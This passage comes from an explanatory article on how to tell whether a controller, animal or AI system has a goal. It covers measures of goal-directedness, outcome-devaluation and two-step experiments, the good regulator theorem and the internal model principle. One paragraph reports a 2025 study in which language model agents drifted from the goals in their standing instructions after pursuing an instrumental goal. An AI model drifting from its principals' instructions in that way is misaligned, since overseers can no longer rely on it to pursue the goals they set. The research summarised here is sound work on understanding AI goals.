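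Controllers A and B would tie on this measure too, because the formula includes only the policy they share. In the leaky room, where both hold the temperature at 18 degrees, the goal "18 degrees" would probably score higher than "20 degrees", even though A stores the number 20. MacDermott and colleagues hope to extend the measure to utility functions that depend on a network's internal states. That could distinguish the controllers, because one could test A for the goal of bringing the room to whatever temperature a certain cell contains, and B has no cell that could be used this way.

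### Should only behaviour count?

The AI safety researcher Adam Shimi argued in *Goal-directedness is behavioral, not structural* (2020) that two systems that behave alike in every environment must be equally goal-directed, even if one is a giant lookup table and the other reasons its way towards a goal. Shimi reasoned that people ask whether an AI system is goal-directed because they want to predict how safe and capable it will be, and that both properties depend only on what the system does. If systems that always behaved alike could differ in goal-directedness, then knowing how goal-directed a system was would be less useful for predicting either property.

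Critics reply that people see a system's behaviour in only some environments, and to predict the rest they need to know how it works inside. For example, the reactor's planning controller and its 201-row table behave almost identically while a stays between −1 and 1, but anyone who had looked inside would know that the table would fail at a = 4. MacDermott and colleagues concede much of the critics' point about their own measure, which can give two nearly identical policies very different scores if one different move at the start takes them into different surroundings. The researchers suggest that reverse-engineering a network might one day reveal what it pursues in a way that is robust to such changes.

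Shimi says much the same. For Shimi, internal structure is often the only evidence of how goal-directed a system is, but it isn't part of the definition. The planner and the table behave differently at a = 4, so the definition allows one to be more goal-directed than the other.

Controllers A and B are a harder case, because they agree at every temperature. Whether they behave differently in some environment depends on what counts as an environment. If a technician doubles the coefficient on the sensed temperature, A still aims at 20 but B now aims at 10. If environments include technicians, the two controllers behave differently, and Shimi's definition doesn't have to treat them alike. If environments include only temperatures, Shimi's premise is wrong, because behaviour doesn't determine everything that matters. A thermostat's owner has good reason to care whether a repair will change its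 target, and an AI developer has the same reason to care whether further training will change a system's goal.

### The stone, the black hole and the missing cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, accept the conclusion Searle thought absurd. They argue that neither observing a system's behaviour nor probing its insides can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score only describes how well the system fits the observer's model of it.

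Three cases are meant to make MEG give the wrong result. In the first, a mouse wanders around a grid that has no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so its wandering looks the same as the best possible search. In the second, a stone that cannot move does as well as any stone could. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so every policy is again the best one.

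These cases are weaker objections than they seem, because all of them score zero. The stone has only one "action", so there is nothing to predict. In the other two cases, every policy achieves the same average utility, so the only policy left to predict with is random choice, which is also the baseline. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is also the highest possible score in a grid without cheese, so it doesn't show that the mouse isn't looking for cheese. That is true, but MacDermott and colleagues already say that a low score means a lack of evidence for goals, not a lack of goals. Rajcic and Søgaard also allow that a newer measure might handle cases like the stone. It first tests what a system can do and then how far it uses those abilities. Arghal and colleagues note that in language models this measure gives results distinct from performance.

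The objection about detail is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece or any piece, to eat now or keep for later, or it may only want to stop being hungry. The observer can always add another condition to the goal, and no list of experiments can rule out every such condition. In the grid with the cliff, MEG could distinguish between a broader and a narrower goal, but it selected the one that better predicted the agent's behaviour rather than the one the agent had been optimised for.

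Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If both mice want the cheese and each can watch the other, the best move for one depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects the first to do. Methods for solving such problems exist, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit, but a system may still have a goal that is hard to calculate from its behaviour.

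### A classifier for goals

Rajcic and Søgaard's main example of looking inside a system is a classifier, a program that sorts examples into types. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) treat a policy as goal-directed if it is more likely to come from optimising some reward than from chance. They generate half of a set of policies at random. For the other half, they make up reward functions and find the best policy for each. They then train a classifier to tell the halves apart. If the classifier gives a policy a probability p of being optimised, the policy's goal-directedness is p/(1 − p). They expect the most far-sighted policies to come from sparse rewards, which only a few situations provide.

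They replaced sparse rewards with sparse training for language models. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 on maths problems, scoring either every word fragment the model predicted or only one chosen at random from each text. A classifier trained on the models' activations learned to distinguish the two kinds of training, and it also worked on models trained on a different set of maths problems.

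This shows that the way a model was trained leaves traces in its activations. Rajcic and Søgaard object that such a classifier's reliability is hard to check without exact criteria for being directed towards a goal. It is also hard to see why sparse training would give a model a distant goal, since scoring one fragment per text trains it to predict text, just as scoring every fragment does.

Xu and Rivera acknowledge that there is no agreed set of goal-directed systems to check a classifier against, and one of their checks failed. In a simulated taxi game, they altered 70 to 80 of the actions in trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. Their classifiers rated the broken policies about as goal-directed as the working ones. They suspect that the classifiers had instead learned to detect how often a policy stays in the same place. They also describe their definition as "agnostic"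 about internal structure, so even a perfect classifier of this kind would not find where a goal is stored.

### A narrower claim

All these arguments concern whether a system as a whole is goal-directed. The claim that Controller A stores its target in a certain memory cell is narrower, and most of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases do not refute it. Suppose someone unplugs A's heater. A can no longer affect the room, so it scores zero, like the mouse without cheese. But the cell still contains 20, and if a technician changes it to 22 and plugs the heater back in, the room will warm to 22, at least if it is well insulated.

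Adding a second controller doesn't change this either. If two copies of Controller A share an insulated room, one set to 20 degrees and the other to 22, the room will settle at 21, where the first cools by 2 units and the second heats by 2. An observer might conclude that the pair has a goal of 21 degrees, but opening the controllers would show that one is set to 20 and the other to 22.

The objection about detail does apply to what the 20 stands for. In McCarthy's example, someone holds a candle under the thermostat, so the sensor can be at 20 degrees while the room is much colder. The device may have failed at its goal of a warm room, or achieved its goal of a warm sensor. The candle raises no doubt about which cell to edit, but changing the 20 to 22 doesn't help to decide between these goals, because without the candle both temperatures would rise together. Rajcic and Søgaard make a similar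 point with a mouse that has learned to find cheese by looking for something yellow. What a goal is about can depend on the world outside the system, and an observer may have to choose between several reasonable answers.

The narrower claim also depends on some of the observer's choices. An observer who treats the multiplication in Controller B as part of its sensor can say that B stores a target of 40 half-degrees. But once the observer has decided which parts belong to the sensor, the effect of changing any one of them is a matter of fact. This is a modest example of the kind of intrinsic difference Searle wanted, though it falls far short of the mind he was concerned with.

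Rajcic and Søgaard's remaining objection is that different systems can carry the same goal in completely different ways. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained probes to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, so Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not directly encode goals.

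The experiment suggests that no single detector will work on every system. A program that finds the target in digital thermostats by reading their memory wouldn't work on a bimetal strip. But the probes had to read weights, whereas Xu and Rivera's classifier read activations, so the experiment doesn't test their method. The probes may also have failed simply because a network's intermediate units, if it has any, can be reordered without changing what it computes, so the same weight can do different jobs in two networks that behave alike.

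More importantly, the networks only sorted points into two groups. They didn't select actions for their effects, so they didn't need a stored goal. Training had built the task into their weights, much as B's designer built the 20 into the 40 and the 2. A search of Controller B for a cell containing 20 would also fail, but that would be no reason to think Controller A lacks one.

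## How do psychologists tell goals from habits in animals?

Psychologists cannot read a rat's goal from a memory cell, as a technician can with some controllers, so they have to infer it from behavior. When a hungry rat presses a lever for food, it may want the food and know that pressing produces it. Psychologists call this goal-directed behavior. Or past rewards may have trained the rat to press whenever it sees the lever, which psychologists call a habit. A habit is a kind of compiled policy, because past rewards shaped it but the rat does not consult them when it acts. Goal-directed and habitual rats may press at the same rate, but around 1980 two Cambridge psychologists found a way to tell them apart by changing how much the rats valued the food while the lever was out of reach.

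### Spoiling the food

In the outcome devaluation test, a rat first learns to press a lever for a food such as sugar pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat as many as it likes or by feeding it some and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and the experimenter counts the presses. A rat that presses because it wants pellets should press less from the start, while a rat that presses out of habit should press as much as before, because making the pellets unattractive hasn't changed the link between the lever and pressing.

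A rat that has recently felt sick might press less for any food. To rule this out, Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), gave hungry rats two kinds of food, one that they earned by pressing and one that came free. They made some rats ill after the earned food and others after the free food. The rats that had turned against the earned food pressed less than the others. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a similar control for fullness. Each mouse was tested twice, each time after 45 minutes with a flavoured drink, once with the flavour it had been earning and once with another. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned.

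In the 1990s, Dickinson and colleagues trained rats to push a single pole one way for one food and the other way for another. Spoiling one food reduced pushes in the direction that had earned it. The rats saw the same pole whichever way they pushed, so this result answers the objection that rats press a lever less only because seeing it reminds them of the spoiled food, and the unpleasant reminder makes them less active.

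The experimenter has to withhold the food because otherwise a rat with a habit could also learn to stop. It would press, taste the spoiled pellet, and press less the next time. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes rats that seem to have done this. Before training, they had received amphetamine, which makes habits form faster. When no food came, the rats that had been ill after eating the pellets pressed as often as the others. When pressing produced pellets again, the rats that had been ill pressed less if they had received no further drug.

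The same rats visited the food tray less than the others even while pressing the lever at full rate. They evidently disliked the food, and the dislike affected their visits to the tray but not their pressing. Finding that dislike in the brain would therefore not show that it controlled their pressing.

Longer training can remove the effect of devaluation. In experiments Adams published in 1982, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back after the experimenter spoiled the pellets, but rats that had made 500 went on pressing about as often as rats whose pellets were still good. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of research on prediction in brains and machines, describes a common explanation, in which the brain runs two controllers and uses whichever is more reliable. The model-based controller uses a world model to work out what an action will lead to, while the model-free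 controller stores a running estimate of the reward that has followed each action. The stored estimates start out poor but improve with training until they are more reliable than the world model's noisier predictions.

But long training doesn't always have this effect. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that even after at least 100 training sessions, rats pressed less for alcohol when they had just drunk some.

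A rat that passes the devaluation test shows two of the five marks of an explicit goal. It uses the value of the food to select its actions, and the experimenter can change that value without changing what the rat knows about the lever. Before the test, the rat has never pressed the lever while disliking the pellets, so no past reward or punishment could have taught it a rule for that case. The test doesn't show that the rat searches, since a rat with one lever could press in proportion to how much it wants the food.

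### Belief and desire

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned this reasoning into a general standard in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990). They proposed that an action is intentional only if it depends on both a belief that the action causes an outcome and a desire for that outcome. Devaluation tests whether the action depends on the desire, but to test whether it depends on the belief, an experimenter has to change what the action causes.

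The usual method is contingency degradation. Suppose a rat can press a lever for food, and a pellet arrives in 5 percent of the seconds in which it presses and never otherwise. The experimenter then adds free pellets in 5 percent of the seconds in which it doesn't press. Pressing now makes no difference to how much food arrives, and rats press less, even though food follows a press as often as before. If reward simply strengthened whatever came just before it, they should keep pressing.

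Rats might press a lever less when food is also given for free because they are full, or busy at the food tray. A model-free learner that stored the average reward for pressing and for not pressing would also press less, because the two averages would be equal. Experimenters can test both explanations by training a rat to perform two actions for two different foods, then giving away only one of the foods. A full rat, or one that tracked only the amount of reward, should cut back on both actions about equally. Rats cut back more on the action that earns the food they now get for free.

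Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails the belief criterion. Heyes and Dickinson discussed an experiment by Wayne Hershberger in which a food bowl moved in the same direction as a chick but twice as far, so the chick could reach it only by walking away. The chicks wanted the food, but they kept running towards the bowl even though this drove it away, so their running did not depend on its effect.

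In a controller, the desire corresponds to a goal representation and the belief to part of a world model. Controller A has only the goal representation. When its heater was rewired to cool the room, it kept behaving as before, much as the chicks did.

### Where the rat keeps the value

Making a rat ill after it eats a food does not always change how much it presses a lever for that food. In the early 1990s, Bernard Balleine and Dickinson made rats ill once after they ate pellets they had earned, then let some of the rats taste the pellets again away from the lever. Only the rats that had tasted the pellets again pressed less in the test, while the others kept pressing as if the pellets were still good.

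Experiments with thirst gave a similar result. Rats that became thirstier did not work harder for a drink unless they had already tried it in that thirstier state. Dickinson and Balleine called this incentive learning.

The value that controls pressing therefore cannot come directly from the state of the body. It seems to be a stored estimate that the rat updates when it eats or drinks, just as a thermostat keeps its old setting until someone changes it, even if the people in the room are cold. This is probably the best behavioural evidence that rats have a separate carrier for the value of an outcome, but it does not show where in the brain that carrier is.

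A rat can also fail the devaluation test without having a habit, because incentive learning means it may be pursuing a goal whose stored value is out of date. Experimenters who pair the food with illness several times usually avoid this problem, since the rat tastes the food again at the second pairing. *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* argues that planning can also produce this failure. For example, a rat that fell ill in its home cage might conclude that pellets are bad there but still good in the box with the lever.

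### Attempts to produce habits in people

Until 2018, only one experiment had shown that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had 31 people press keys for two snacks, then eat one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing.

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five attempts to produce such habits, all of which failed.

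| What people did | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue |
| Pressed pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per cue | 48, or 96 over two days |
| Pressed keys for pictures of coins | 43 | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue |
| Pressed keys for M&Ms and Fritos | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses |
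| Pressed keys for M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses |

In the shock experiment, the researchers devalued one response by disconnecting the electrodes from one wrist. People then responded 74 percent less on that side and 2 percent less on the other, and this difference was not reliably smaller after longer training. The last two experiments closely copied Tricomi's. In each of those two and in the coin experiment, the data were about four times as likely if training length made no difference as if it did.

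De Wit and colleagues leave open the possibility that people can form habits. Participants made some responses for devalued outcomes in every experiment, and they might have made more after months of practice. The instructions may also have reminded participants of the goal, since those in the snack experiments heard every day that they could stop pressing if they did not want any more. Giving rats a choice between two actions during training can prevent habits from forming, and people in the first three experiments always had two pedals or keys to choose from.

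The researchers also point out that the test measures only the balance between habits and goal-directed control, so a person who keeps responding may have strong habits or weak goal-directed control. Earlier experiments had found that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder are less sensitive to devaluation, and many readers took this as a sign of excessive habits. De Wit and colleagues think weaker goal-directed control is more likely, partly because patients who failed the test also tended to know less about which response earned which outcome.

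*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* later reported inducing habits with a game on people's phones. Longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation, but the most engaged players, who had practised and won the most, were more likely to stay goal-directed. Repetition alone therefore doesn't seem to explain when behaviour becomes habitual.

### The two-step task

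The devaluation test usually gives one comparison per animal, at the end of training. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task that lets researchers check for signs of planning on every trial. A person chooses between two symbols, which we can call left and right. Left leads to a pink screen 70 percent of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, and right does the reverse. Each screen offers two more options, each with its own chance of winning money. These chances drift slowly, so people have to keep learning.

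Trials that take the rare route help distinguish a model-free learner from a planner. Suppose someone chooses left, lands on the blue screen and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose left again, because left came before the win. A planner becomes more likely to choose right, which leads to blue 70% of the time. If the win raises the planner's estimate of its chances on blue from 0.5 to 0.6, while pink stays at 0.5, then left is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and right is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57. After a loss on the rare route, the model-free learner tends to switch and the planner tends to stay.

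Daw and colleagues gave the task to 17 people, for 201 trials each, and found both patterns. In the model that fitted best, the typical person weighted past reward at 61 percent and planning at 39 percent. Based on the theory of two systems, the researchers expected signals in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to unexpected rewards, to reflect only model-free learning, but brain scans showed that they reflected both kinds of learning.

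The two-step task tests for a world model rather than a goal, because the planner and the model-free learner both work for money throughout and the money never loses its value. Planning in this task does seem to be related to sensitivity to devaluation. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* describes giving the same people both kinds of test, and de Wit and colleagues report that in two such studies, people who planned more were also more sensitive to devaluation. The model-free measure did not predict sensitivity in either study. But in the phone experiment, planning predicted neither habits nor goal-directed behaviour.

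People who don't plan in this task may also have little reason to. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports that in the original version of the task, simulated planners do more work than simulated model-free learners but win no more money.

### Looking like a planner without planning

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, used simulations to show that model-free strategies can "masquerade as being model-based" in some conditions. A simple example is the rule "choose left if the last win was on pink, and right if it was on blue". Someone who chooses left, lands on blue and wins will switch to right, as a planner would. But the rule only connects a memory of the last win to an action, and contains no information about where left and right lead.

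A person with 201 trials has little time to learn such a rule, but a laboratory animal may do thousands. Experimenters can make the rule useless by reversing the routes from time to time, so that left starts leading mostly to blue. A planner that notices the change will adjust, but an animal following the fixed rule will go to the wrong screen. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task for mice with these reversals.

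However, changing the task also changes what a planner should do. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* gives an example in which every option on both screens wins 80 percent of the time. Averaged over wins and losses, a simulated planner is less likely to repeat its choice after a common route than after a rare one. In the original task, the route alone should make no difference, so a researcher who expected that pattern could misinterpret the planner's behavior.

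The planning pattern can also come from a neural network that nobody designed to plan. In *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System* (2018), Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network, which has a memory because its activations carry over from one step to the next. They used a model-free method to adjust its weights over many rounds of a two-step task, then fixed the weights and tested it on the task again. Its choices followed the planning pattern, even though it could now adapt only through its activations.

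This example shows that model-free training doesn't have to produce a model-free learner. But the choices alone don't show whether the network was a planner that had learned how the task works or a compiled policy with a memory, using a rule like the one about the last win.

### Between habit and planning

Planning and storing past rewards are not the only options. A learner can store the places it usually ends up after each choice, and separately what each place is worth. This is called the successor representation. The value of a choice s is then

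V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′),

where M(s, s′) is the number of future visits to place s′ that the learner expects after s, and R(s′) is the reward there. Many versions count later visits for less, but the example below ignores this.

Suppose a rat chooses between two doors. The left door leads through corridor 1 to room 1, which has 10 pieces of cheese. The right door leads through corridor 2 to room 2, which has 1 piece. For the left door, the rat expects one visit to room 1 and none to room 2, so the door is worth 1 × 10 + 0 × 1 = 10. The right door is worth 0 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 1.

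The experimenter now swaps the cheese and places the rat directly in each room to show it the change. The rat updates R, which makes the left door worth 1 × 1 + 0 × 10 = 1 and the right door worth 10. The rat then goes right without having to try the doors again.

Suppose the experimenter instead leaves the cheese alone and swaps the far ends of the corridors. The rat starts in each corridor and finds that corridor 1 now leads to room 2. It can update its expected visits for the corridors, but not for the doors, because it has not used them since the change. Its expected visits for the left door still include room 1, so it still values that door at 10 and goes the wrong way.

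| What the rat uses | After the cheese moves | After the corridors change |
|---|---|---|
| Past reward for each door | Goes left, wrongly | Goes left, wrongly |
| Successor representation | Goes right | Goes left, wrongly |
| Planning with a map | Goes right | Goes right |

*Predictive representations* points out that a model-free learner, a planner and any mixture of the two should make the same choices after a change in rewards as after a change in routes. In experiments with this design, people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed routes. This suggests that they rely partly on something like a successor representation, but not entirely, since they also adjusted somewhat to changed routes.

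A learner of this kind has a goal that the experimenter can change, but part of its world model is computed in advance, so it would pass the devaluation test without simulating what happens next. The visits it expects also depend on its past choices. If a rat that learns this way has always turned left at a fork, it expects no visits to the room on the right, so discovering cheese there will not make it more likely to head for the fork.

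### The same tests on artificial agents

An artificial agent should be a better subject for these tests than a rat, because experimenters can copy it exactly, train the copies for different lengths of time and read everything inside them. But many of the most similar experiments on artificial agents leave out a step that matters in the animal tests.

*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes a simulation of overtraining. For 100 to 2,000 trials, an agent chose between "lever press", which gave a reward of 1 on half of presses, and "leisure", which always gave 0.1. The lever then stopped giving rewards. For another 750 trials, leisure gave either 0.1 or 1.1, and the researchers measured how often the agent still pressed. Because the agent kept receiving rewards during this phase, the result measures how quickly new learning replaces old. To test whether the agent was using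 a stored goal, the researchers would have had to change the reward's value while the agent had no access to the lever, then measure its pressing without feedback.

Language models can show something that resembles overtraining. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), agents pursued an instrumental goal for a time and then had to return to the goal in their standing instructions. The longer they had pursued the instrumental goal, the further they strayed from those instructions. A rat with a habit keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, whereas these agents' statements about their goals usually matched their behaviour, and when they strayed they mostly described a mixture of the two goals. This looks more like a change in the goal than in the link between goal and action, so it may not be a habit. However, an agent could also have inferred the goal it stated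 from the record of what it had just done.

A subject can also persist with a goal while its actions keep changing. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a game in which players fill nets with animals and decide on each trial whether to stay with the current net. People tend to persist long after another choice has become better, and GPT-5 persisted even more. The offers appeared in random order, so GPT-5 was not just repeating the first option on the list. When it did switch, it chose the best alternative as efficiently as people did. Someone who counted only its failures to switch might have mistaken its commitment to a goal for a habit.

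*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) uses an experimental design from the psychologist Edward Tolman. Tolman let rats explore a maze without food, and their performance once food appeared was evidence that they had already learned the maze's layout. In the 2026 study, language models learned to operate graphical interfaces first without rewards and then with them, and ended up slightly better than models that had received rewards throughout. This suggests that the models also learned something useful without reward, but the result concerns their knowledge of the environment, not their goals.

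Behavioural tests are harder to interpret for language models than for rats, because language models are trained on text that describes psychology experiments, and some are also trained on the results. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises claims about Centaur, a language model trained on records of people's choices in experiments, including the two-step task. Centaur's makers tested whether it could generalise by replacing the task's story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, but they kept the structure of the decisions the same. Matching people's choices in the new version is therefore weak evidence that Centaur makes choices the way people do.

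In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) describe a devaluation test that deals with much of this, though they have not yet run it. They would reward one copy of an agent for its responses to cues for a short time, and an identical copy for much longer. They would then make the outcome worthless, either by telling the copies that it is or by setting the reward to zero in a separate phase without saying so, and test both without feedback. A third copy would get no training, only a description of the other copies' history. If it behaved the same way as the trained copies, their behaviour could have come from reading about habits rather than from training.

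They would also ask the agent which response earns which outcome, and switch off its pathway from cue to response. If a strong habit was overriding an intact goal, the agent should know the outcomes and, with that pathway off, start adjusting its responses to their value. If goals only weakly controlled its behavior, it should know less about the outcomes, and switching off the pathway should not make it adjust its responses to their value.

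This assumes that the agent has separate parts for habits and goals, which a trained network may not. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on planning tasks inspired by rodent experiments. The network stored intermediate results in its memory of earlier steps and retrieved them when it had to choose, a strategy that is neither standard model-free learning nor standard planning. An experimenter looking for a habit pathway to switch off in such a network might not find one.

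## Does good control require a model or a goal inside the controller?

Several researchers have tried to prove that any controller that performs well enough must contain certain parts, whoever or whatever built it. If such a proof covered goals, good performance could show that a controller stores its target, without anyone inspecting its internals. Performance at one task can't be enough, because controllers A and B have identical records. A proof needs a further assumption, such as a wide range of tasks or a limit on memory.

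### The good regulator theorem

The best-known result of this kind comes from early cybernetics. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that controlling a complicated system, such as the traffic around an airport, requires making a model of it. They thought the same must be true of brains. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* counts more than 1,700 citations of their paper and notes that people still dispute whether their paper proves the claim in its title.

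In their set-up, the system is in some state S, the regulator does something, R, and the two together produce an outcome, Z. Conant and Ashby first define good regulation as keeping the outcome within a set of good outcomes, such as those in which a hunter's shot hits the pheasant. For the theorem they switch to another standard, the entropy of the outcome:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it grows as the outcomes become more varied. The best regulator keeps entropy as low as possible.

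Suppose half of all days are hot and half are cold, and a greenhouse regulator can either heat or cool. Heating on a cold day or cooling on a hot one keeps the greenhouse mild. This regulator always heats on cold days and usually cools on hot ones, but on one hot day in five it heats instead and scorches the plants. The greenhouse is then mild on 90 percent of days and scorching on 10 percent, so the entropy of the outcome is 0.47 bits. If the regulator cooled on every hot day, the entropy would be zero.

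The proof generalises this. If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another from the same state, it could always produce whichever is more common overall. That would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the best regulator must produce a single outcome from each state. Two different actions may still lead to that outcome, but choosing between them at random is "unnecessarily complex". Removing the random choice leaves a rule that assigns one action to each state, and Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system.

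This is a very weak sense of "model". Jonathan Richens and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* that the rule could assign the same action to every state and still count as a model. The theorem also assumes that the regulator sees the state perfectly, so the regulator doesn't have to infer it. Controllers A and B both have a model in this sense, since each assigns one output to each temperature.

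The theorem implies even less about goals, because low entropy requires only that an outcome be predictable, not that it be desirable. Harwood, who has written several explanations of the theorem, repeats another author's example of a thermostat that brings a room to 350°F almost every time, which makes it an excellent regulator by this standard. Conant and Ashby's original set of good outcomes would exclude 350°F, but whoever is judging the regulator chooses that set.

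### Making the regulator remember

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thought the 1970 paper might have the most misleading title and summary of any mathematics paper. He proposed a repair in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). He first makes a small change, giving the regulator sensor data, X, instead of the state. If X is enough to work out the state, the best simple regulator will act as though it had worked out the state and then chosen its action. But it could still map X directly to the action, as a compiled policy does.

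Wentworth forces the regulator to have a model by splitting its information into two rounds. The regulator first receives X, stores a summary M, and loses the rest. It then receives Y, which determines what problem it faces. It has to act on M and Y alone.

For example, suppose the greenhouse controller reads its instruments in the afternoon and stores a summary. In the evening, it learns the price of covering the plants for the night. Frost would do £100 of damage, so covering them is worthwhile if £100 times the probability of frost is more than the price. If the price is always £30, the summary needs to record only whether the probability is above 30 percent. If the price may be £30 or £60, the summary must record whether the probability is below 30 percent, between 30 and 60 percent, or above 60 percent. If any price is possible, the summary must record the probability itself, because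 any two different probabilities call for different decisions at some price. If the controller must also use as little storage as possible, the summary should record nothing else.

Wentworth proves that M then corresponds one-to-one with the probabilities of the system's possible states, given X. The proof assumes that the regulator makes the best possible decisions, stores as little as it can, and receives its information in two rounds, with enough different possible problems in the second. A real controller that stores extra data or makes occasional mistakes does not meet these strict conditions.

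This is much closer to a model that an engineer could find, because M is an internal state that a later stage uses. But M is only part of a world model, because it estimates the current state and not the effects of actions. Knowledge of those effects must be somewhere in the second stage, though the proof does not show in what form. M also leaves out the goal. In the greenhouse, the controller receives the price from outside each evening, and the £100 is built into the decision rule.

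### Thermostats without models

A blunter objection to the claim that good regulators need models is that some controllers work well without one. A cruise control keeps a car near its set speed on hilly roads, but nothing inside it stands for hills. To an engineer, a model is a set of quantities whose relationships match those of the things they stand for. The planning controllers of an oil refinery have such models. A thermostat's reading matches the room's temperature, but so does a thermometer's, and a thermometer controls nothing. The thermostat works because of its rule for turning on the heat, and that rule is not a copy of anything outside it. The designer may have used a model to choose the rule, but the thermostat doesn't need that model to follow the rule.

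One reply is to define a model by mutual information, which measures how much learning about one thing reduces uncertainty about another. On this definition, a controller has a model of its environment if someone who had the controller could describe the environment in a shorter message than they could without it. A thermostat easily meets this definition, as it did the similar one in *The Algorithmic Regulator*.

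In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an environment with n states and m actions, and an observer who initially thinks every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely. They prove that learning which fixed rule from states to actions earns the most reward gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

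With three states and two actions, for example, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules. Swapping the effects of the two actions in one state also swaps which of them is better there, so by symmetry each rule is best in an eighth of all environments. Learning which rule is best therefore eliminates seven eighths of the environments, which amounts to 3 bits of information. A complete description of such an environment takes 12 separate probabilities, so 3 bits specify very little of it.

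The amount of information is the same for any reward that is not equal in all states, so an observer cannot use it to tell which goal the rule serves. The observer needs to know the goal to interpret the rule. For example, a mouse that turns left may be heading for cheese on the left or avoiding a cat on the right. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form of the information, and their result applies to a lookup table as well as to a planner.

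The argument over thermostats is therefore partly about what "model" means. Mutual information is a fair measure of what someone could learn from a controller, but the engineer's definition is more useful for predicting what a technician will find inside one. Harwood describes the good regulator theorem as a toy model. A critic had asked for a practical example that included time, feedback and influences hidden from the regulator, and Harwood doubted that any example could meet all of these requirements.

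### What perfect control requires

Control engineers have a stronger theorem about models, and the leaky room is a good place to see it at work. Let x be the room's temperature, u the heat from the controller, and d the heat from sunlight, with the street at 0 degrees. Suppose the temperature changes at the rate

x' = −x + u + d,

with a target of 20 and d = 5. Under the rule u = 9(20 − x), the temperature stops changing when 10x = 185, so the room settles at 18.5. A stronger response brings it closer. With 99 in place of 9, it settles at 19.85, but no finite number brings it all the way to 20.

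An integrator does. This is a part that accumulates the error over time, so its stored value z changes at the rate

z' = 0.5(20 − x),

and the controller supplies u = z. The stored value keeps changing until the error is zero, so the room can settle only at 20. It then needs 20 units of heat and gets 5 from the sun, which means that z has settled at 15. If clouds cut off the sunlight, z rises to 20. In general it settles at 20 − d, so someone who knew the target could work out the sunlight from the number in the controller. No sensor measures sunlight, and nobody programmed that number.

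A designer who knew about the sunlight could reach 20 without an integrator by using u = 15 + 9(20 − x), but this works only while conditions stay the same. If the sunlight d rises to 6, the room settles at 20.1, and if the walls start to leak heat a fifth faster, it settles at 19.6. The integrator brings the room back to 20 in both cases. But when the walls leak faster, z settles at 19 rather than 15, even though the sunlight is still 5 units. The stored number is the amount of heat the room needs from the controller, and the disturbance can be worked out from it only by someone who already knows the target and how fast the walls leak.

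Francis and Wonham (1975) proved a general version of this for linear systems in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*. They showed that a regulator that keeps working despite small changes in the system's parameters needs both feedback from the quantity it regulates and an internal model of the "dynamic structure" of the disturbances and target signals it must handle. They returned to the subject in *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976). In a later note of the same name, Wonham (2018) wrote informally that "a good controller incorporates a model of the dynamics that generate the ..." it has to track.

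"Dynamic structure" means the way a signal changes, not its current value. Steady sunlight satisfies d' = 0, and an integrator with no error satisfies z' = 0, so the integrator can reproduce any constant. It can't reproduce a growing signal without error. If the sunlight increases by 0.1 units a minute, z has to fall by 0.1 a minute, which requires a lasting error, so the room settles at 20.2. A second integrator removes this error. To cancel a daily rise and fall exactly, the controller needs a part that can oscillate with a 24-hour period.

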